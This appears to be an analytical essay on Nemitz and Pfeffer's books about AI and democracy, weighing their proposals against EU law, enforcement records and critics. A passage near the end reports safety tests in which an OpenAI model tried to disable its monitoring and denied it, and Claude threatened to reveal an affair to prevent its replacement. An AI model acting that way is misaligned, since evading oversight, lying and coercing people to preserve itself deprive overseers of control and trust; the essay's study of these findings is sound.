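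Pfeffer and colleagues are right that providers of AI for recruitment, education or credit scoring check their own systems, but some other systems need outside assessment. Where product law already requires an outside inspection of a device, as it does for many medical devices, that inspection also covers the AI inside it. Providers of biometric systems need an outside assessment too, unless they follow harmonised standards, the official technical norms that create a presumption of compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, makes the Commission responsible for some of these assessments and clarifies that a high-risk AI component does not automatically mean the whole product needs outside inspection.

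Nemitz and Pfeffer do not discuss one limit of the comparison with medicines. Regulators approve a drug for a particular illness, after trials that compare patients who took it with patients who did not. A general-purpose chatbot has no single use that could be tested this way. An authority could test it for dangerous abilities before release, but passing would show much less than a successful drug trial does. The medicines model is therefore much better suited to a system that reads X-rays than to the chatbots that worry Nemitz and Pfeffer most.

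### Machine speech and the same-act rule

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, is broader than the disclosure rule Nemitz proposed because it also applies outside politics. Providers must design AI systems that interact with people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images and sound in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

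That exception covers the citizen who polishes a letter with AI and signs it, but it also gives a propagandist an easy excuse. The larger difference is that Nemitz also wanted to hold the platforms responsible. The AI Act puts the duty on those who make and use the AI, and the operator of a network of false accounts is the least likely to comply. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms and their content, mentions labels as one measure that very large platforms may take against such risks, but only for deceptive images, sound and video. That measure would not cover text written by the ten thousand artificial voices in a political forum.

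No EU law contains the general rule that an act illegal for a person is illegal for an AI. Article 5 of the AI Act instead lists prohibited practices, and other laws still apply. One prohibition applies regardless of intent, an approach Nemitz suggested. It covers AI that uses manipulative techniques with the aim or the effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour and harming them.

Regulation 2026/1744 added a prohibition that deals with intent more carefully. It covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the law by selling a system intended for this purpose, or one for which such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A user breaks it only by using a system in order to make such material, not by producing it accidentally.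 Nemitz's formula would treat accidental and deliberate acts alike. Legislators avoided this by writing a specific rule, but they will have to write another when a new kind of abuse appears.

### Platforms and election advertising

The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose services many businesses need in order to reach their customers. In September 2023, the Commission named the first gatekeepers, including all five GAFAM companies and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

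Nemitz and Pfeffer wanted messengers and social networks to interconnect to break the network effect. If a user of a small messenger could write to everyone on WhatsApp, she could leave WhatsApp and still reach her contacts there. Article 7 of the DMA requires gatekeepers to connect their messengers free of charge with any rival that asks, while preserving the security of the messages. The duty began with messages between two people, extended to groups after two years and will cover calls after four. Social networks are exempt, although the DMA requires the Commission to consider including them. This omission is serious for the book's argument because public debate takes place far more on social networks than in private messages.

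EU law comes closer to meeting the demand for platform neutrality. Under Article 6 of the DMA, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of competitors, or use the private data of businesses on its platform to compete with them. The ranking rule belongs to the DMA, although Pfeffer and colleagues attribute it to the Digital Services Act. The DMA generally only requires gatekeepers to inform the Commission of planned takeovers, but Pfeffer and colleagues present it as a way to prevent the systematic purchase of start-ups.

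Nemitz and Pfeffer also wanted to apply the separation of powers to platforms. Amazon, for example, sells its own goods on the marketplace it runs, so it makes the rules for its competitors. The DMA regulates this conflict of interest without removing it. Under Article 18, the Commission can pursue structural remedies, which may include the sale of part of the business, only if it has found against a gatekeeper three times within eight years. Pfeffer and colleagues' conclusion that the DMA cannot break up existing oligopolies is therefore too strong, but the law still falls short of what they want, which is for authorities to act against dominance before anyone has abused it.

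The EU has adopted the book's proposals on election advertising. Since October 2025, Regulation 2024/900 has required political advertisements to carry a label that names the sponsor and shows whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. Online targeting with personal data requires explicit consent, and advertisers may not profile people using sensitive data such as their political opinions. Google and Meta announced in response that they would stop selling political advertising in the EU. Candidates still depend on the same platforms, but they now have to reach voters through unpaid posts, and the companies' algorithms determine how many people see those posts.

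No EU law includes the book's proposed duty to tell the truth. Pfeffer and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the EU still has no legal basis for punishing companies that knowingly make false statements to the Commission, Parliament or Council in legislative hearings.

### Did the authors' work inspire the AI Act?

In the foreword to the English edition, dated April 2023, Nemitz and Pfeffer write that the AI Act "has been inspired by our work". A footnote refers to Nemitz's 2018 paper.

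The book appeared too late to influence the basic decisions behind the AI Act. Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on AI in July 2019, before she became President of the Commission. In February 2020, five months before the book appeared, the Commission published a White Paper that proposed binding requirements and prior testing for high-risk AI. The 2018 paper was early enough to influence these decisions, and it has a good deal in common with the Act, including testing before sale, monitoring afterwards and telling people when they are dealing with a machine.

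Similarities between the book's proposals and EU law are weak evidence that Nemitz influenced the law, because he took much of his programme from sources that other officials also knew. His paper cites the GDPR's impact assessments and the approval of medicines. It also cites a European Parliament resolution of February 2017 on robotics, which Nemitz calls the most elaborate plan so far for an EU agency to certify and register AI systems before use. The AI Act's certification procedures come from EU product safety law, which had applied them to toys and machinery for years.

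The case for influence is stronger for Germany's Data Ethics Commission, on which Nemitz sat. In October 2019 it recommended an EU regulation that would sort algorithmic systems into five levels according to the harm they could do. Systems at the bottom would face no special rules, those in the middle might need a licence, and those at the top would be banned. Prinzip Mensch calls on Germany and the EU to put this recommendation into practice. The European Commission's White Paper mentioned the five levels but used a simpler division into high-risk AI and the rest. The draft law of April 2021 moved closer to the German scheme, with bans at the top and almost no duties at the bottom.

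This is evidence of a committee's influence, but Nemitz and Pfeffer present it as evidence of their own work's influence. The Act is organised around levels of risk, and the 2018 paper they cite has no such scheme. The Commission's department for communications networks drafted the law, while Nemitz worked in the justice department. Commission departments comment on one another's drafts, so he may well have contributed, but the foreword contains no evidence that he did.

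The timing also counts against the claim. The parts of the AI Act that most resemble Nemitz's three levels are the fundamental rights assessment in Article 27 and the right to an explanation in Article 86. Neither was in the Commission's draft, and Parliament added both to its position in June 2023, two months after the date of the foreword. Pfeffer and colleagues credit Parliament with the assessment. Nemitz anticipated much of the Act and took part in the debate that led to it, but the evidence does not show that he inspired it.

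### The retreat since 2025

The 2023 foreword also said that a separate law would settle civil liability for AI. The Commission had proposed this law as a directive in September 2022. It would have helped people suing over harm from AI to obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and under certain conditions courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

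A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. But it covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not help a job applicant rejected by a faulty system.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became Regulation 2026/1744. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates for these duties as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

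The regulation gives practical reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, many member states had not set up the necessary authorities, and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023, and the two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

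Other changes reduce the duties themselves. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI; they only have to take measures that support this understanding. Medium-sized firms receive some of the relief that the Act had reserved for small ones. The Commission may limit the AI Act's requirements where product law offers equivalent protection. But the regulation also gives the Commission's AI Office wider powers over systems built on a company's own general-purpose models.

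Pfeffer and colleagues wrote while the proposal was still being negotiated, and they object mainly to the procedure. They say the Commission ignored its own standards for prior consultation and impact assessment, and left itself open to the charge of giving in to lobbyists. They note that the technology industry spent 151 million euros on lobbying in Brussels in 2025. The regulation does refer to consultations with stakeholders, so their complaint that the Commission did not consult publicly and transparently is at least disputed. Their complaint about impact assessment is stronger, because the EU postponed its main protections without the thorough study that Nemitz had wanted before any major decision about AI.

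The 2020 book lists long transition periods and demands for special laws instead of general ones among the lobby's tools, and the amendments contain some of both. Lobbying may not have produced them, since companies could hardly follow standards that did not exist. But the delay shows a problem for the essentiality principle. Parliament passed the law but left the technical detail to private standards bodies, and application of the law was delayed when those bodies fell behind.

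The ban on AI for making intimate images complicates the book's case for technology-neutral law. Legislators added it because such tools had spread since 2024 and the AI Act's list of prohibited practices did not cover them. A more general prohibition might have covered them, but it would have been harder for companies to apply.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the changes from the other side, arguing that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. Her view can be reconciled with that of Pfeffer and colleagues, since a postponement keeps the rules she finds excessive while delaying the protection they want now.

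Regulation 2026/1744 does not amend the GDPR. The Commission proposed changes to data protection separately, also in November 2025, and justified them as simplification and greater legal certainty. Under this proposal, companies could more easily rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI with personal data, and information would count as personal data only for those who have realistic means of identifying the person. Pfeffer and colleagues reply that AI makes people easier to identify and manipulate, so data protection has to become stronger.

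Nemitz's example of gait recognition shows the possible effect of the proposed definition of personal data. Under that definition, a shop that films its customers from behind and has no means of identifying them might not be processing personal data. A company with gait recognition software would be, if it obtained the same film. The GDPR would still adapt to new technology, as Nemitz had predicted, but its protection might begin only when the recordings reached someone able to identify the customers.

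## How the book was received and how its authors restated their case

G. Günter Voß (2021), an emeritus professor of sociology at Chemnitz, reviewed the book in *Künstliche Intelligenz und technologische Macht*. He called it an inspiring and timely manifesto but criticised most of its parts. Years before the EU began to postpone its own rules, he doubted that it could fulfil the hopes Nemitz and Pfeffer had placed in it. He concluded that the book is worth reading but demands patience and sometimes indulgence.

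The English edition by Nemitz and Pfeffer opens with publisher's endorsements, which are shorter and warmer. Without assessing the book's arguments, Janosch Delcker of Politico Europe called it "The book Silicon Valley won't like", the filmmaker Alexander Kluge praised it as a big hit, and Alexander Pentland of the MIT Media Lab urged the US Congress to act.

### Voß's objections

Voß found the book exciting where it described how hippie libertarianism, military cybernetics and social Darwinism had shaped the founders of the digital economy, which he thought few readers would know. He wrote that he had rarely seen proposals for digital policy presented with such expertise. The philosophical chapters impressed him less. They sometimes reminded him of remedial teaching, and he advised readers interested in Hans Jonas to read Jonas's own work.

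He complained that AI is marginal in a book whose subtitle refers to the age of AI. Nemitz and Pfeffer could reply that this follows from their thesis, since they treat AI as one of ten technologies and want readers to judge it together with the firms that own it. That justifies giving AI little space, but not the lack of an explanation of how it works. Anyone deciding whether an authority may use an inexplicable program needs to know what makes it inexplicable. Pfeffer and colleagues made up for this in 2026 with a chapter on how AI systems work and another on their limits.

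Voß was right about China. In early 2021 he already considered it a mistake that the book hardly mentions Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. Nemitz and Pfeffer use China as an example of a state that dominates people by technical means, but their chapter on business models covers only the five American companies. The Commission has since named ByteDance a gatekeeper alongside them. In 2026, Pfeffer and colleagues still named only American companies in their list of seven leading AI companies.

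Voß also suspected that Nemitz and Pfeffer had not taken seriously Shoshana Zuboff's central economic argument, that data are a fundamentally new raw material. The English edition does discuss her, with one section on her account of the digital business model and another offering a European view of it. But Nemitz and Pfeffer treat data profiles as one of eight sources of power, whereas for Zuboff the extraction of data defines the whole system. The difference matters for policy, because someone who agrees with her will want to stop the extraction itself and will expect little from connected messengers or neutral platforms. Pfeffer and colleagues have moved closer to her. They call personal data the source of the power to manipulate people, and they want authorities to ban comprehensive personality profiles, which they believe already violate the GDPR.

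The charge that little in the book is original is largely fair. Voß extended it to the political demands, many of which Nemitz had borrowed from data protection and medicines law. But originality matters less in a legislative programme than in a theory, and a parliament has good reason to prefer instruments that have worked elsewhere.

Voß thought the chapters on public debate showed a journalist's ties to the big German media companies. Pfeffer does have a stake in the subject. According to the biographical notes of Pfeffer and colleagues, he is the founding director of a non-profit organisation that campaigns for a European news platform. Nemitz's rule that everyone in the debate should disclose such interests applies to Pfeffer too.

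### Do the authorities enforce the law?

Voß objected most seriously to what he called an unbroken optimism about regulation. He thought the condition of the EU gave reason for considerable doubt, especially since Nemitz and Pfeffer themselves describe the companies' power as almost inescapable. He added that they repeatedly praise the GDPR and leave out most criticism of it.

The optimism was partly justified, since the EU did pass the laws. Whether they change what companies do depends on how the authorities enforce them. Fortune (2025) reported the first fines under the DMA, from April 2025. Apple was fined 500 million euros for preventing app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store, and Meta 200 million for making users either pay or consent to the use of their data. Both companies appealed that July, according to Agence Europe's *Apple and Meta appeal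 their fines to Court of Justice of EU*. Apple argued that the decision went far beyond what the law requires.

The largest DMA case so far concerns Google. In July 2026, the European Commission fined the company 460 million euros for favouring its own services in search results and 430 million euros for restricting app developers (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The decision came 28 months after the Commission opened its investigation in March 2024. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that critics dismissed the sum as negligible. They have a point, since it amounts to roughly one day of revenue for Google's parent company Alphabet, which took in more than 400 billion dollars in 2025.

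Besides the fine, Google risked periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it did not comply within 60 days. Before the decision, it had begun testing a different display of shopping, hotel and flight results, which the European Commission called substantial progress. If Google is changing its search page to avoid a larger penalty, it is doing what Nemitz predicted companies would do under a law with real sanctions.

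The courts have mostly supported the Commission, but slowly. The General Court announced in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026) that it had dismissed Apple's challenge to being designated a gatekeeper for the App Store and the iPhone's operating system. The cases began in 2023 and 2024. The same month, Google lost its final appeal against a fine of 4.1 billion euros over Android. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine* that the case had lasted eight years. It was brought under ordinary competition law, and the EU created the DMA partly to avoid such delays.

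The GDPR has produced larger fines than the DMA. Ireland's data protection authority supervises many American companies because their European headquarters are there. It fined Meta 1.2 billion euros in May 2023 for transferring personal data to the United States, and TikTok 530 million euros in May 2025, mainly for transfers to China. Both companies challenged the decisions in court.

Voß was therefore right to doubt the speed of enforcement and the size of the penalties, but wrong to doubt that the EU would act against the biggest companies, which it did even under pressure from the Trump administration. So far this record supports the hope that law can correct particular practices, but gives much less support to the hope that it can reduce the companies' overall power.

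### The foreword of 2023

Nemitz and Pfeffer wrote their new foreword in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. In 2020 they had asked how people can control the machine, and had added the question of who controls the owners of AI. They now treat the two questions as parts of one control problem. People may lose control of the technology, or a few owners may control it so completely that no democracy can hold them to account.

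That spring, Elon Musk and more than a thousand others called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Nemitz and Pfeffer considered a pause for reflection sensible in principle but completely unrealistic, because hardly anyone would observe it in a global race. They also thought the appeal focused too much on a coming superintelligence, when AI without any consciousness can already do immense damage.

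The objection to the pause fits their general view of voluntary commitments. It does not settle whether a pause required by law would work, and a global race makes binding rules difficult too. Pfeffer and colleagues give a partial answer in their discussion of international "red lines", which are limits on AI that no state or company may cross. If a majority of states adopted such limits, American and Chinese companies would have to respect them to sell their systems in those countries, even if their own governments refused to sign. The limits would do little about a model that a company or an army keeps for its own use.

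A measure that helps with one side of the control problem can make the other side worse. The foreword gives the example of OpenAI, which refused to publish its algorithms and training data, officially for security reasons. Nemitz and Pfeffer see this as a return to secret knowledge, held by a company with growing influence over how people write and think. They demand that the public be able to inspect the code and that every generated text name its sources. But publishing everything would give more people access to a technology they believe is dangerous. Inspection by an independent authority would avoid part of this conflict and suit their argument better than full publication.

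Nemitz and Pfeffer wrote that the risk from superintelligence might still be low, but that its consequences would be so great that people must investigate it and steer present AI accordingly. This argument again applies the precautionary principle, and it gives the distant danger more weight than it had in the book, which ranked rule by technology ahead of rule of technology.

### From passing laws to enforcing them

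*The Open Future and its Enemies*, whose title alludes to Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, followed in April 2026. Jürgen Pfeffer, a professor of computational social science in Munich, joined as third author. The opponents have changed since 2020, and the three authors now see an alliance between technology companies and authoritarian politicians who openly want to dismantle laws. In their view, companies therefore no longer need to offer ethics as a polite alternative to regulation.

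Nemitz and Pfeffer write that most of the more than 80 ethics codes for AI have become insignificant, and that there is no evidence the codes changed how the largest companies behave. They cite no study that looked for an effect, so this does not show that the codes had none. They still value ethics as a guide for individuals, and belong to a group of sixteen experts who have agreed on ten rules for the digital world.

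Nemitz and Pfeffer have also become more critical of "risk-based" legislation. In the 2023 foreword they praised the AI Act for its risk-based classification, but they now argue that this approach limits law to protecting consumers, when a democracy should use it to shape the future. They want the next law to go beyond preventing harm and oblige AI systems and platforms to respect fundamental rights, support democracy and obey the law by design. A court can examine whether a system respects rights, but a duty to support democracy would require somebody to decide which chatbot answers do so, and a government could abuse that power.

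Nemitz and Pfeffer also criticise AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. They argue that if the state pays for safety research, the public bears the costs and the companies keep the profits, as happened with nuclear power. They credit the idea of the institutes to Boris Johnson, but Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute in October 2023, more than a year after Johnson had left office.

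The argument about costs is reasonable, but a fee on developers would address it without closing any institute. The institutes also provide some of the independent testing that Pfeffer and colleagues find lacking in the AI Act. An authority that had to rely on the companies' own research would be less able to enforce rules. Their objection that governments have founded institutes instead of passing binding laws is stronger, because a body that depends on a developer's consent cannot stop a release.

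Enforcement is now their main concern, and they accept much of what Voß had found missing from the book. Too many data protection authorities, they write, spend their time justifying why they do little. Companies challenge every adverse decision up to the highest court, so a small authority knows that a case will occupy its staff for years. The authorities also divide the work by subject, while the companies use the same data for many purposes and can break several laws at once.

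Pfeffer and colleagues want every digital law to be enforceable in three ways: by authorities, through lawsuits by the people affected and through lawsuits by civil society groups. The GDPR offers all three in many cases, but it is unclear whether someone who complains under the AI Act can force an authority to act. They argue that authorities should not be free to ignore complaints about fundamental rights. They also want a European law that lets authorities share what they find in investigations, and eventually a single agency for competition, consumer protection, data protection and AI. Their model is the US Federal Trade Commission, which imposed a penalty of several billion dollars on Facebook for breaking its privacy promises.

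A dispute over Google's search data illustrates the case for a single agency. In July 2026, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (European Commission, 2026) announced that Google must open Android features to competing AI services and give other search engines access to search data. Google appealed and objected that it would have to share people's private search history "without sufficient anonymization" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). Google has an obvious interest in this argument, but the conflict between competition and privacy is real, and one agency could weigh both.

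A single agency would also be easier to capture. Pfeffer and colleagues report that the Trump administration has made restricting the FTC's independence a central aim. They reply that the law must guarantee a European agency's independence. But their preference for divided power is a reason to choose the more modest proposal, in which separate authorities would share evidence.

### Alignment with the law

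Researchers usually call an AI system aligned if it pursues the goals that its developers or users intend. Pfeffer and colleagues also require an aligned system to respect constitutional rights, statutes and the public interest. A program that helps its owner evade taxes could count as aligned under the usual definition, but not under theirs. Their definition also offers an answer to whose values an AI should follow, because a democratic law is a compromise that people with different values have already reached.

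This answer depends on the quality of the law. A Chinese chatbot that withholds information on forbidden topics may fully comply with Chinese rules. Pfeffer and colleagues also criticise President Trump's order of July 2025 against "woke AI" in the federal government, although a supplier who follows it is obeying an official rule. They therefore need a standard that ranks above the rules in force. Constitutional rights can provide one in a democracy, but a developer who sells worldwide will still face conflicting demands.

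Nemitz and Pfeffer have become more sceptical about technical solutions. In 2020 they adopted Stuart Russell's view that an AI should turn to a human being when values are at stake. In 2026 Pfeffer and colleagues objected that the system would first have to recognise every such case without error, and that programmers would have to state human values precisely. The first objection is serious, but in the second they overlook Russell's proposal that the machine should start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. He proposed this because he too thought that nobody could write human values down completely.

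Nemitz and Pfeffer call most talk of superintelligence's imminent arrival a diversion from the power that companies already hold, yet they devote several pages to its danger. They also argue that controlling a superintelligence is impossible by definition, since humans cannot control a machine that is superior to them in every respect. This conclusion does not follow, because superior ability does not determine what a machine aims at, and a very capable system might still accept correction. If control were impossible, the only regulation that could help would be a ban on building such a machine.

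Pfeffer and colleagues' evidence from existing systems is more useful. In a safety test in 2024, an OpenAI model read that operators were watching it and would shut it down if it missed certain targets. It tried to disable the monitoring program and then denied it. In another test, Anthropic's model Claude threatened to expose an employee's affair to prevent its own replacement. Pfeffer and colleagues rightly conclude that a control problem can arise without consciousness or superintelligence. But they call such behaviour "logically almost inevitable", although OpenAI reported that its model tried to disable the monitoring in only about 5 per cent of runs. The tests show that the behaviour can occur, which is reason enough to require testing before release.

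### The limits of AI and the proofs of autumn 2026

Pfeffer and colleagues also argue from mathematics that AI has permanent limits. They rely mainly on Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of writing one program that can determine, for every program and every input, whether the computation will ever stop. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite. Either prediction would be wrong, so the first program cannot exist.

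They infer that no AI can guarantee correct behaviour in every conceivable situation, which is plausible. But their claim that a machine more intelligent than humans would also be more fallible does not follow, because Turing's theorem does not connect greater intelligence with more errors. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove that a particular program stops or stays within certain bounds. Since no automatic test can certify every possible AI system as safe, legislators also need monitoring and liability after a system goes on sale.

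In the German edition of the sequel, *Die offene Zukunft und ihre Feinde*, Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz (2026) make the book's boldest claim, that inventing new things to solve problems will stay out of AI's reach for a very long time. They reason that language models represent only the average of the knowledge they contain, while each human being can begin something new. Elsewhere they are more cautious and admit that nobody knows when a different kind of AI might make a breakthrough possible.

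Events refuted the claim within about six months, when AI produced mathematical results that averaging existing knowledge does not explain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to certain difficult tasks. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Aaronson's "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) describes a paper that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on 23 November. It solves a decades-old problem with a method that makes no random choices and finds the links of lowest total weight that connect a network, in time proportional to the network's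 size. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

Pfeffer and colleagues wrote about inventing new things to overcome challenges and solve problems, and AI has now done that. A defender of their claim could reply that humans posed the problems AI solved, and that a computer can check a mathematical proof step by step. Nobody can check a pension reform that way, because people disagree about what would make it a good one. But this reply defends a different claim, that AI should not decide what a society wants.

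The main argument for law does not depend on the false claim. Under the essentiality principle, parliament decides essential matters because its members answer to voters, not because they are more inventive than a machine. The argument from concentrated power becomes stronger, since a company that owns an inventive machine has an advantage that Nemitz and Pfeffer could only partly foresee in 2020. The argument from precaution also becomes stronger, because a system that can find new solutions may also find new ways around its safeguards.

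The argument is weaker where Pfeffer and colleagues call the promises of AI impossible and its dangers very real. If AI could not fulfil its promises, society would lose little under a strict law. But a machine that can produce new mathematics may also help find new medicines, a benefit they themselves consider possible, and delaying it could then harm patients. Parliament would still have the right to decide, but its members would have to weigh the lost benefits of waiting as well as the risks of going ahead.
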